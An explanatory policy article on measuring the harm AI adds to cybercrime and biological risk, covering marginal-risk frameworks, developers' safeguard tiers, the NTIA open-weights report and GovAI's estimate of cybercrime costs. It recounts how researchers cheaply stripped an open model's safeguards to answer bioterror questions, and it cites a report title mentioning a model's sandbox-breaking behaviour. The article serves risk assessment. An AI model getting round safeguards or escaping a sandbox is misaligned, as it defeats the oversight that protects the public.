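# The harm AI adds as a measure for cyber and biological safeguards

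## What AI adds to harm and how it differs from total losses

Companies that build large AI models limit the help those models give in cybersecurity and biology, because the same request may be as useful to a criminal as to a network engineer or a vaccine researcher. These limits, usually called safeguards, include refusals trained into the model, classifiers (smaller AI systems that check traffic and block some of it), and access reserved for users whose identity and work the developer has verified.

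People who disagree about how strict cyber and biological safeguards should be often argue from the size of the damage. Those who want tighter limits on cyber requests point out that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars every year. Others worry more about biology because an engineered pandemic, though it would be rare, could cost trillions of dollars in addition to the deaths.

A decision about safeguards should depend on how much harm AI adds and how much of that added harm a safeguard can prevent, rather than on the total losses from cybercrime or a pandemic. Criminals robbed people online long before they could use chatbots, and limits on AI models do nothing about the frauds and break-ins that would happen anyway. Similarly, an engineered pandemic could come from a state laboratory that didn't need a language model, and the size of the losses wouldn't show whether AI had made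 the pandemic more likely.

### Total losses, AI-added harm and preventable harm

Total losses are all the harm from a kind of event in a given period, whatever part AI played. AI-added harm is the expected harm with an AI system in use minus the expected harm at a baseline, which in the simplest case is a world without AI. It is also called marginal risk, a term that *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies to models whose parameters anyone can download. Preventable harm is the part of AI-added harm that a particular safeguard would stop, even after attackers switched to other available tools. It may be a small fraction of total losses.

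Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a proposal for common danger thresholds across AI companies, calculate AI-added harm as the difference between two products:

AI-added harm = (attempts × chance of success × harm per success, with AI) − (attempts × chance of success × harm per success, without AI)

Total harm is the sum of the harm from each route of attack. AI can raise it by leading to more attempts, making each attempt more likely to succeed, or making each success more damaging.

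In a hypothetical kind of fraud, criminals without AI make 1,000 attempts a year and succeed in 2% of them. Each success costs the victim $100,000, so 20 victims lose $2.0 million. With AI, criminals make 1,500 attempts a year and succeed in 2.4% of them, so 36 victims lose $3.6 million. AI adds $1.6 million of those total losses.

Most of the increase comes from the extra attempts, which would have added $1.0 million even at the old success rate. The higher success rate would have added $0.4 million on the old number of attempts. The remaining $0.2 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often. A researcher who tested only how well criminals perform with AI would see the rise from 2% to 2.4% and miss the larger part of the added damage. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the gain in a person's performance at a task that comes from AI access, and this added capability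 causes harm only if somebody uses it.

Now suppose the developer shuts all these criminals out of its model. Some give up, but others move to a rival company's model that serves them nearly as well, and total losses fall to $3.2 million. The safeguard has prevented $0.4 million in losses, a quarter of what AI added. Citing the original $3.6 million total as the safeguard's benefit would overstate it ninefold.

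Police records could produce another figure, the AI-involved loss. If criminals used a chatbot in all 1,500 attempts, police would correctly record the whole $3.6 million as involving AI, even though $2.0 million would have been lost without it. AI-involved loss is much easier to collect than AI-added harm because nobody has to estimate what would have happened without AI.

An attempt usually succeeds only if every step in a chain goes right, so Anterola and colleagues calculate its chance of success by multiplying the chances of the steps, each conditional on success in the earlier ones. With three steps at 50%, 50% and 8%, the whole attempt succeeds 2% of the time. Raising the first step to 60% increases this to 2.4%, as in the fraud example. But if one step is close to impossible and AI does not help with it, the overall chance stays near zero even if AI greatly improves the chances of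 the other steps. They expect this to matter more in biology, where several barriers are physical or depend on hands-on skill that a person cannot easily learn from text. They also warn that treating a barrier as a single fixed step understates the risk when an attacker can choose between several ways past it.

Defenders also use AI, and the formula can account for this. If better filters cut the criminals' success rate to 1.2%, then 1,500 attempts would cost $1.8 million, less than the $2.0 million in the world without AI, and AI-added harm would be negative. Anterola and colleagues set the defensive benefit to zero in their cyber calculation, so their result is gross harm, which they treat as an upper bound in that respect. Safeguards could still be useful if the net figure were negative, because a measure that kept criminals out and let defenders in would reduce losses further, though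 one that shut out both might raise them.

Totals still matter because the harm AI adds depends on both the percentage increase and the losses it applies to. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the present cost at about $500 billion a year. At that scale, a 20% rise adds $100 billion. If AI doubled the losses from a type of crime that costs $1 billion a year, it would add only $1 billion. Strictly, the percentage should be applied to losses without AI, but victim surveys measure total losses, which include any harm AI has already added. The total is a reasonable approximation while that added harm is small, but it becomes less accurate as more criminals use AI.

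### Expected harm and tail risk

Frauds are so common that their cost in one year is a reasonable guide to their cost in the next. Pandemics are too rare for this, so analysts compare the two using expected harm, which is the probability of each possible event multiplied by its severity, summed over all the events.

The harm AI adds depends on how much it changes the probability of a disaster, as well as on the disaster's size. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an engineered pandemic would cost $10 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year. Its expected harm is $10 billion a year. If AI doubled the chance, it would add another $10 billion a year, about as much as a 2% rise in cybercrime. If AI instead raised the chance to 1 in 100, it would add $90 billion a year, even though the pandemic itself would still cost $10 trillion.

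Experience can't easily settle the question either. If the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic is 1 in 1,000, a decade without one is about 99% likely. If AI doubled that chance, such a decade would still be about 98% likely. Ten years without an engineered pandemic would therefore be little evidence of whether AI had doubled the risk or left it unchanged.

Tail risk is the risk from rare, very severe events, and there is a case for giving it more weight than its expected harm alone would suggest. The world economy can absorb a loss of $10 billion every year. A loss of $10 trillion once in a thousand years has the same annual average, but it happens all at once and brings deaths that no later spending can reverse. However, the probabilities of such events are often little better than guesses, and multiplying a guess by a large enough severity will justify almost any restriction. Giving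 tail risk extra weight is a judgement about what society can bear, and analysts who do so still need to ask whether AI has changed the odds.

Anterola and colleagues measure biological harm in casualties, which avoids a disputed conversion of lives into dollars. They note that this harm can still be compared with cybercrime in dollars, but the comparison requires putting a monetary value on each life. They do not estimate an expected number of casualties because they judge the biological evidence too thin for a numerical threshold.

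Laws can also measure harm per incident rather than per year. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, sets its threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A thousand separate frauds of a million dollars each would add up to a billion dollars, but each would fall far below the threshold. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti observe that companies' own safety frameworks also tend to focus on single large events, while cybercrime causes harm through many small ones. A developer that watches only for large attacks could miss a large total of AI-added harm.

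### What to compare with

Any figure for the harm AI adds depends on the baseline. An analyst can compare a new model with no AI, with what a person can find through an internet search, or with models already available. Kapoor and colleagues also allow for hypothetical baselines, such as the same model released in a more restricted way.

In the fraud example, the model adds $1.6 million in harm compared with a world that has no AI. Compared with a world in which criminals already have the rival model, it adds only $0.4 million, which is the most its developer could prevent by acting alone. A developer has good reason to use the narrower comparison when deciding on its own safeguards. But the rival's developer can make the same calculation and also find that its model adds little harm. Both may then leave their models open, although together they could have prevented the whole $1.6 million.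 Anterola and colleagues describe this as a coordination problem, in which one company's measures work less well if others do not adopt comparable ones. A baseline made of other available models also rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger one.

Companies have not agreed on a baseline. In its September 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind judged cyber capabilities against a world without generative AI. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI judged biological capabilities by whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021, a baseline that stays fixed as the technology advances. The same framework's cyber thresholds described what a model can do without comparing it to what an attacker could already do by other means.

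### How developers now treat cyber and biological requests

Anthropic offers one model under two names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with different access to cybersecurity and biology. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that strong safeguards in these fields allow it to offer Fable to all users, while organisations with beneficial work in them can apply for Mythos. Fable's classifiers block high-risk cyber tasks and most biology research, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Another Claude model answers the blocked requests, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

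Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests by task, and its rules for Fable 5, an earlier version, sorted them into four groups. It prohibits work such as building ransomware, which helps attackers far more than defenders. It also blocks high-risk work that professionals do every day, such as penetration testing (trial attacks on a system with its owner's permission), until it can better confirm who is asking. It intends to allow many low-risk requests that could help either side, though its classifiers stop a large share of them as a safety margin. It also intends to allow ordinary defensive work, such as secure coding and analyzing system logs.

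Whether an AI model adds harm by searching for software flaws depends on the baseline. Anthropic aims to block Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and treats searches for flaws those models can find as low-risk. In effect, this rule is based on the harm AI adds, with other available models as the baseline. Anthropic reasons that defenders gain more than attackers from learning about a flaw, so blocking discoveries that anyone could make elsewhere would hinder defenders and do little to stop attackers.

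Anthropic restricted biology much more broadly, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two reasons: harmful work can look like ordinary research (makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent), and misuse could be catastrophic. The company's tests also indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities available nowhere else. The argument therefore rests partly on AI-added harm and partly on tail risk, and tail risk seems to be the main reason Anthropic was willing to block so many harmless questions at launch. An update in August 2026 cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, which mainly helped people with health and study questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted.

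Both sets of limits have since loosened. Pogorelec reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic describes the safeguards as equally robust. If they are, the blocks that were removed had been preventing very little harm.

Even so, the cyber limits remain severe. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026), Anthropic said its generally available models block most cyber work, and it opened three tiers of access for security professionals who pass its checks. A similar programme serves life scientists. Vetted organisations in both fields can now use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic explains in *Claude Mythos 5.2* that it restricts access because a model this capable could do harm as well as good.

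OpenAI also reserves some capabilities for selected users. Its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was its first model to reach the level of cyber capability it calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In response, OpenAI strengthened its protections against misuse. Before the release, it had announced that a group of testers would get access for advanced cyber work first, and that wider access for defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

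In biology, OpenAI builds one layer of protection into the model and puts another around it. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested the later GPT-6.2 Astra with different layers switched off, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) distinguishes the model's own refusals from the classifiers in the surrounding system. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among the safeguards for GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for life-science research.

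## The 2024 framework for judging open models by marginal risk

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards depend on each company keeping control of its model. A developer gives up that control when it publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, run it on their own machines and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse. The developer can't see what people do with it and can't take it back. In 2023, after Meta released capable open-weight models, researchers and officials argued over whether governments should restrict such releases. The idea of marginal risk developed during that debate.

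### An exercise without an internet-only group

In October 2023, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and SecureBio published *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, a study of Meta's Llama 2. They recruited 17 people, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and asked them to pose as bioterrorists seeking the 1918 influenza virus. The team chose this virus partly because present-day immunity makes it unlikely to cause another pandemic. The participants asked two versions of the model openly malicious questions, one version with Meta's safeguards and one without.

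The version with safeguards almost always refused these requests, while the version without them nearly always tried to help. No participant gathered everything they needed in the one to three hours available, though one came very close. Invented facts and references wasted much of the participants' time. Removing the safeguards cost about $200, while renting the computing power to train such a model would have cost $3 million to $6 million. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would give more people the means to acquire pandemic agents, however good the original safeguards were. They proposed making developers who release weights liable for catastrophes above a set size and requiring them to carry insurance.

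But the exercise had no group that used only the internet, so comparing the two versions of Llama 2 shows how much the safeguards held back, not how much the model added to the web search that participants could also use.

Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argued that the model made information easier to find and understand, not that it provided information unavailable elsewhere, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible. If so, a model could add harm by increasing both the number of attempts and their chance of success. A comparison with an internet-only group could have shown whether the model made planning an attack quicker or more accurate, though not whether more people would attempt one.

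A colleague at SecureBio made a similar criticism in a personal blog post, *Public Weights?* (2023). The colleague agreed that the exercise showed how easily others can strip the safeguards from a published model, but wanted a follow-up with a group that had no language model before deciding whether current models already helped. The colleague guessed that such a group would do quite a bit worse, though a prediction market put the chance of that at 17%. Gopal's team later accepted in an online discussion that the exercise did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but they stood by their argument about future models.

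### The six steps, applied to software flaws and biology

Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors held a workshop on open models in September 2023, a month before the MIT result appeared. That December, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) called marginal risk "the critical question" and described the evidence for it as "quite limited". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* set out the full framework in February 2024. Its 25 authors came from universities, civil society groups and companies, including Meta.

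The framework has six steps, adapted from how computer security specialists analyse threats. Kapoor and colleagues worked through them for one cybersecurity threat, the automated search for software flaws. They didn't do the same for biology, but their criticisms of the MIT exercise indicate much of what such an analysis would need.

**Threat identification.** Analysts start by specifying the misuse, who would carry it out and with what resources. In the cyber example, the attackers range from individual hackers to state-backed groups. Kapoor and colleagues treat writing malware as a separate threat and complain that researchers often lump the two together. The MIT team clearly specified its threat as an untrained person obtaining a pandemic virus. A state laboratory would need a separate analysis.

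**Existing risk.** The next step is to establish how much danger there would be without open models. Attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs to make it fail. They also need only one usable flaw, while defenders must protect against all of them. For biology, analysts would need to know who could already make a dangerous virus and how. Gopal and colleagues cited an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers have the skills to assemble an influenza virus, but did not examine how a terrorist might proceed without AI.

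**Existing defences.** Organisations protect their software in layers, so that a single flaw does not expose everything. They run fuzzers themselves, and many pay outsiders who report flaws. Defences in biology include immunity from earlier pandemics and controls on buying materials and equipment. Kapoor and colleagues faulted the MIT paper for omitting the purchase controls and for not assessing how well any of the defences worked.

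**Evidence of marginal risk.** Only at this step do analysts ask what open models add. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used an open model to find software flaws. They also compared open models with closed ones, whose weights the developer doesn't release. ChatGPT, a closed model, and Llama 2, an open one, both spotted a recently disclosed flaw in code they were given. A closed model's developer can monitor such requests but may not be able to tell which are malicious, because programmers ask for the same help. In biology, this step calls for comparisons with an internet search and with closed models, whose safeguards people can sometimes get around. The MIT exercise made neither comparison. In a post about the framework, its lead authors called the exercise a "cautionary tale" and noted that follow-up studies by RAND and OpenAI, which included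 internet-only groups, found no significant advantage from language models.

**Ease of defending against new risks.** Defenders can respond to a new threat, sometimes with the same technology. Language models can help fuzzers test more of a program and can explain what a piece of malware does. Kapoor and colleagues expected automation to favour defenders, who have better access to their own systems. There is less reason for optimism about biology. Gopal and colleagues pointed out that the virus behind COVID-19 spread around the world in weeks, while countermeasures took more than a year to develop and distribute. They proposed liability and insurance as a remedy, but Kapoor and colleagues objected that the proposal included no evidence it would work.

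**Uncertainty and assumptions.** The favourable cyber assessment was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and fund their use, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. A biological assessment would depend on how quickly models improve and whether extra training could enable them to help with entirely new pathogens.

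Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk at that time in the automated search for software flaws. They applied the same six steps to fake sexual images of real people and reached the opposite conclusion. Users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, incidents had already caused clear harm, and the available defences were weak.

### How earlier studies scored

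Kapoor and colleagues then scored one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse. They found no evidence of marginal risk in the studies of tailored phishing emails, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, and some in those of voice-cloning scams and fake sexual images. Only the study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material covered all six steps. The researchers measured how common such images were on the forums they examined and traced most of them to an open family of image models.

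The MIT paper fully addressed only threat identification. It partly covered existing defences and received no credit on the other four steps. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that a low score did not make a study wrong, but meant that it could not show, on its own, that open models had increased the risk to society.

One reader questioned the score for the phishing study, which had shown that language models could produce personalised emails in bulk. The authors replied that the study had not shown that the emails could get past spam filters, or that open models were worse than closed ones. They argued that the text of a phishing email can be innocent, with the harm contained in a link the model never processes. The reader answered that a company running a closed model can also look at a customer's other requests. This objection is reasonable, but settling it would require data on how often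 companies catch phishers that way.

Other readers took "marginal" to mean "small". One objected that the risk had not been low for the company that lost $25 million to a faked video of its finance chief. The authors replied that they meant risk compared with closed models and other technology, and were not claiming that it was low in general. The confusion is understandable, since the paper did call the marginal risk low in its main cyber example.

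### The US government's use of the idea

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required a report on open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, was assigned the report and received 332 public comments. Meta, Microsoft, civil liberties groups and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security urged it to consider marginal risk. NTIA published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*, in July 2024.

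NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from search engines, other technologies and smaller AI models. It also had to come from future releases and add to the risk from models people could already download. NTIA added that the existence of other unsafe systems did not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

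The NTIA report's chapter on public safety applied marginal risk to both cyber and biological threats. NTIA found the marginal cyber risk unclear and thought that phishing and similar deception might be the largest part of that risk in the near term. On biological and other weapons of mass destruction, it stated that no current model, open or closed, gave uplift beyond what was available on the internet. Evidence from later trials and incidents has superseded these judgements, which were about the models of 2024.

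NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor specific risks, set a threshold for each, and consider intervening if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Closed models would provide early warning, because open models tend to acquire the same abilities later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway". It admitted that the government could not yet monitor and respond to many of these risks.

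### When the evidence is missing

A lack of evidence that open models add risk does not show that the added risk is low. The MIT exercise had no internet-only group, so it did not measure what Llama 2 added beyond the internet and could not show that the model was either dangerous or harmless. The same is true of the other studies that scored nothing on this step.

The two claims are easy to confuse. NTIA says that no model gave uplift, but in the same chapter it says the comparison between open models and other sources of information "remains unclear". The cyber assessment by Kapoor and colleagues is better supported because they gave reasons to expect a low risk, such as the tools attackers already had. But the lack of known successful attacks adds little to their case unless someone could have detected them. An attacker who uses a downloaded model to find a flaw has no reason to report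 it, and the model's developer has no records to check.

Even a controlled trial can miss a real effect if it has few participants. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of people could draw up a workable plan using the internet alone and 20% could do so with a model's help. In more than a quarter of trials with 17 people in each group, the group with the model would do no better than the group without it.

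This matters more for open weights than for most products because the release is permanent. NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after a dangerous model was public, yet it wanted significant evidence of risk before the government restricted access. Under that rule, officials could wait for proof until it was too late to act. NTIA's main argument for waiting was that a ban would prevent researchers from gathering evidence and would sacrifice the benefits of open models in the meantime. That argument is strong when the worst plausible outcome is some additional phishing, but much weaker when it is a pandemic.

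Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the framework as a complete rule for such decisions. They noted that it cannot weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and does not cover unforeseen dangers. They also warned that a low marginal risk today does not prove that the risk will stay low.

Developers still use marginal risk when deciding whether to release weights, but measurements of it remain scarce. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing each open model with existing tools and closed models, and reports that most current evaluations do not do this systematically.

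## The estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year

To estimate in dollars how much harm AI adds to cybercrime, an analyst needs to know roughly what cybercrime already costs. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains its estimate of about $500 billion a year. The report estimates total losses and leaves it to others, including the builders of later risk models that start from this total, to estimate the percentage that AI adds.

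### Why earlier estimates ranged from billions to trillions

Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates, which ran from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. Much of the spread comes from people counting different things. A United Nations agency estimated that scam centres in Southeast Asia take in $27.4 billion to $36.5 billion a year, which may be right for scam centres but omits most other cybercrime. Analysts who trace payments into criminals' cryptocurrency wallets miss whatever victims pay by other means. A forum discussion, *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year*, notes that "cost" has at least two meanings, including the money actually spent and how much bigger the economy would be without cybercrime, which is usually larger.

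Some of the largest figures come from three models that the research organisation RAND published in 2018, with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. For the first two, RAND calculated what attackers could destroy or steal if they succeeded everywhere, without considering how likely the attacks were. In the second, it treated every asset as exposed, which it acknowledged would include a cornfield. For the third, it assumed that whole industries would suffer the same proportional losses as the victims of about 900 recorded incidents. Those incidents were costlier than typical ones, and the resulting total equals about 22% of the world's economic output. Lukosiute and colleagues treat all three totals as estimates of the most that could be at risk, and note that RAND wasn't trying to measure actual losses.

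Security companies also have a commercial reason to publicise large numbers, and some publish no method. One of them, eSentire, put the cost for 2024 at $9.5 trillion. Some earlier estimates were lower. *Net Losses*, by the Washington think tank CSIS with the security company McAfee, put the likely cost at more than $400 billion a year.

The GovAI estimate covers both attacks on computer systems and online fraud. It includes money lost to criminals, the cost of responding to incidents, and spending on defence. It leaves out stolen intellectual property, damage to reputations, harm to national security, the distress of victims and the loss of trust in online services. The authors consider these costs real, and possibly larger than the ones they count, but too hard to measure.

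### Losses to businesses

The business estimate starts from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), for which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) questioned a random sample of 2,180 firms. Of these, 43% had identified a breach or attack in the previous year. Among that 43%, 16% suffered a harmful outcome such as stolen money or lost access to files, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Multiplying the three figures gives an average of £568, or about $726, per UK firm, including those that lost nothing. Lukosiute and colleagues then scale this up to the world.

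| Step | Multiply by | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Worst incident, averaged over all firms | – | $726 per firm |
| Add the firm's other incidents | 3 | $2,178 per firm |
| All UK firms with employees | 1.4 million | $3.0 billion |
| Add the UK public sector | 1.8 | $5.5 billion |
| From the UK to the world | 32 | $176 billion |

The paper rounds the result up to $200 billion. In the last two steps, it assumes that losses are proportional to economic activity, so a hospital or an Indian manufacturer would lose as much, relative to its size, as a British firm.

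Lukosiute and colleagues acknowledge that their multiplier of 3 is a guess. Firms that identified any attack had about 20 a year on average, but the survey asked only about the cost of the worst one. If the others cost nothing, the multiplier would be 1 and the world total would fall to about $59 billion. If all 20 were equally bad, the total would be about $1.2 trillion. The authors chose a number near the low end of this range because a few incidents probably cause most of the damage.

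The GovAI calculation implies that UK firms lose about £2.4 billion a year, before scaling for the public sector and the rest of the world. KPMG's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* (2025), which DSIT commissioned, puts the figure at £14.7 billion, six times as much. KPMG used an earlier edition of the survey only for the share of firms that suffered a harmful attack costing more than £500, which came to about 85,000 firms. It based the cost of each attack, about £195,000 on average, mostly on American data.

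KPMG rejected the survey's own cost figures because many firms don't track what an attack costs them, and because a sample can miss the few worst attacks. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shows how damaging the worst attacks can be. *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the attack led the government to guarantee a £1.5 billion loan, and that the Bank of England judged it had contributed to slower growth. A random sample of 2,180 firms would probably miss the one firm hit that badly in a year.

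However, KPMG's American data came from publicly reported incidents, which tend to be the costly ones. Lukosiute and colleagues criticise RAND's third model for the same bias. The true figure plausibly lies between the two. Scaling KPMG's figure to the world with GovAI's multipliers would give more than $1 trillion for businesses and public bodies alone.

The omitted costs could matter as much as the choice of data. DSIT's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025) includes an estimate that attacks aimed at intellectual property cost the UK between £1 billion and £8.5 billion in 2024. The upper figure is more than three times the total loss to UK firms implied by the GovAI calculation.

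### Losses to individuals and spending on defence

For individuals, Lukosiute and colleagues use a 2020 survey by Breen, Herley and Redmiles, which asked about 10,000 American adults about six kinds of cybercrime. Multiplying the share of people who suffered each kind by the average loss, and adding the results, gives about $49 per adult per year. Bank and card fraud accounts for $38 of this, with about 1.1% of adults losing an average of $3,546 each.

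The calculation adds 25% for inflation and divides by the six kinds' share of all cybercrime against individuals. It then multiplies by 267 million American adults and by 3.8, the ratio of the world economy to the US economy.

The report's table of inputs lists the share as 14%, but the formula in the same table uses 30%. With 30%, the calculation gives about $207 billion, close to the $200 billion that the report uses. With 14%, it gives about $444 billion. The table gives $240 billion, which neither share produces. It also cites an appendix for the 14%, but the report does not contain that appendix.

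Lukosiute and colleagues follow Breen and her co-authors in defending 30% as the six crimes' share of the number of incidents. But dividing by that share assumes the other crimes cost as much per incident as the six in the survey. Lukosiute and colleagues concede that the share of money lost may be the better measure, because cryptocurrency and investment fraud have grown greatly since 2020. Those frauds can take a person's savings, so $200 billion is more likely too low than too high on this point. Using 14% would raise the overall total from $500 billion to nearly $750 billion.

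The last component is cybersecurity spending. Three market research firms put the worldwide total for 2024 at between $155 billion and $244 billion, and the authors use $200 billion as a rough midpoint. Some of this spending goes to incident response, which the business estimate already covers. The authors don't know how much, so they assume half and add only the other $100 billion.

The three components sum to $500 billion, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The authors set the interval by judgement and show no calculation for it. Its lower end is hard to reconcile with their own figures, because defence alone would account for the whole $100 billion and leave nothing for losses. To check direct losses, they scaled up complaints to the FBI and got a range of $70 billion to $630 billion. The evidence supports a cost in the hundreds of billions of dollars much better than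 it supports $500 billion in particular.

### How small an increase would cross a damage threshold

The paper compares its estimate of cybercrime's yearly cost with the amounts of damage that developers and lawmakers have treated as catastrophic. OpenAI's safety framework refers to hundreds of billions of dollars, and Anthropic's original policy used a similar level before the company dropped the number. xAI and California's SB 53 both use $1 billion. Dividing each amount by the yearly cost of cybercrime gives the proportional increase in that cost that AI would have to cause.

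| AI-added harm per year | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Lukosiute and colleagues consider a 20% increase fairly modest and think criminals could achieve it by using existing methods more efficiently. That conclusion depends heavily on the total, because at the low end of the interval AI would have to double cybercrime, rather than increase it by 20%, to add $100 billion. The conclusion about the lowest threshold is more secure, because an increase of 1% or less would be enough to add $1 billion anywhere in the interval.

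The percentage also depends on which costs AI can raise. Defence spending does not necessarily grow when criminals succeed more often. If AI raised only the $400 billion in losses and response costs, adding $100 billion would take a 25% increase. If it raised only the half of that $400 billion that falls on businesses and public bodies, it would take a 50% increase. This matters for safeguards because a classifier that blocks requests to break into networks may not stop a criminal from using a chatbot to write to romance scam victims.

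### Why an increase would not show up in the totals

The report's main warning is that nobody could detect increases of this size in data on total losses. Victims report only some crimes, definitions change, and countries measure losses differently.

Variation in survey errors from year to year is a bigger obstacle than the width of the interval. If a survey understated losses by half every year, it would still show a 20% rise correctly. With figures from the 2024 edition of the UK survey (50%, 13% and £6,940), the business calculation gives £451 per firm. The 2025 figures give £568, 26% more. Scaled to the world, the difference is about $36 billion. Yet the share of firms reporting any attack had fallen, and the rise in the share of those firms with a harmful outcome was not statistically significant.

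Such swings are likely because a few victims suffer most of the losses. Only 181 firms contributed to the £8,260 average, and half of them put their cost at £370 or less. Among charities, one reply of £350,000 pushed the average for harmful attacks to £21,540, from £1,850 a year earlier. The same reply from one of the 181 firms would have raised the business average by about 23%, if all answers counted equally.

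A Microsoft technical report, *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), found this problem in most surveys of cybercrime losses, where one or two answers sometimes account for more than half of an estimate. Mistakes also tend to push estimates up, because nobody can report a loss below zero. In an example quoted in Schneier on Security's *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons*, researchers survey 5,000 people and scale the answers to a population of 200 million, so one person who falsely claims to have lost $25,000 adds $1 billion to the estimate. In GovAI's calculation for individuals, which scales up from 10,000 Americans to the whole world, the same false claim would add more than $10 billion, which is as large as one of the increases in AI-added harm that analysts would want to detect.

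The UK government has since stopped publishing the average that the business estimate requires. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) calls the mean "not a robust statistical indicator" and gives medians and ranges instead. These describe a typical firm better, but multiplying a median by the number of firms doesn't give a total. Even simpler figures, such as the share of all firms that suffered a harmful attack, are too noisy. That share rose by nearly a fifth, from 6.9% to 8.2%, while DSIT described the underlying rates as consistent with the year before.

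Better surveys would reduce the noise in the estimate, but they would not show what caused a rise in losses. Losses could grow because people hold more cryptocurrency or because police closed fewer scam centres. They could also stay level while AI helped criminals and defenders equally, which would hide a large amount of harm that safeguards might have prevented.

Lukosiute and colleagues therefore propose looking for the effects of AI more directly. They would choose a set of typical attacks, weighted by how much each type contributes to total losses, and track signs of AI use in each. Possible signs include AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in the workforce of fraud operations. Tests of what models can do at each stage of an attack would add evidence. A standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists would then judge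 whether AI had raised the damage from a type of crime by a set amount, such as 20%.

Most of these signs would show that AI was involved, not that it added harm, since a criminal might have written the same malware by hand. Changes in the scam workforce would also be hard to interpret. The UN estimates that criminals may be forcing about 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams. Their number might fall while losses rose if AI could run scams more cheaply than captive workers, but gangs might want more workers if AI made each one more productive. The panel would have no reliable total against which to check its interpretation. Even so, it could notice a change in criminal methods, and identify the type of crime affected, years before loss data showed whether AI had added harm.

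### Many small losses and one catastrophe

Developers' damage thresholds focus on single events, yet even the largest attacks have cost far less than a year of ordinary cybercrime. WannaCry, a computer worm that locked victims' files around the world in 2017, cost at most about $10 billion by the estimate the paper cites, which is a fiftieth of its $500 billion estimate for an ordinary year.

A single event on the scale of the highest thresholds would be unprecedented. In a report on the US power grid in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* collection, Matthew van der Merwe concludes that a catastrophic attack would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week. This would be roughly 10,000 times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid to date. Lower thresholds are easier to reach. KPMG estimated for the UK government that a hypothetical attack on Britain's railways would cost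 about £1.8 billion for a week of disruption, though it rated the likelihood as low.

There is a good case for counting the many small losses in full. A billion dollars stolen from 100,000 households is at least as bad for the victims as a billion-dollar loss at one insured company. Lukosiute and colleagues add that European rules may already require developers to consider such losses. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a risk that developers must assess, and does not require the harm to come from one event.

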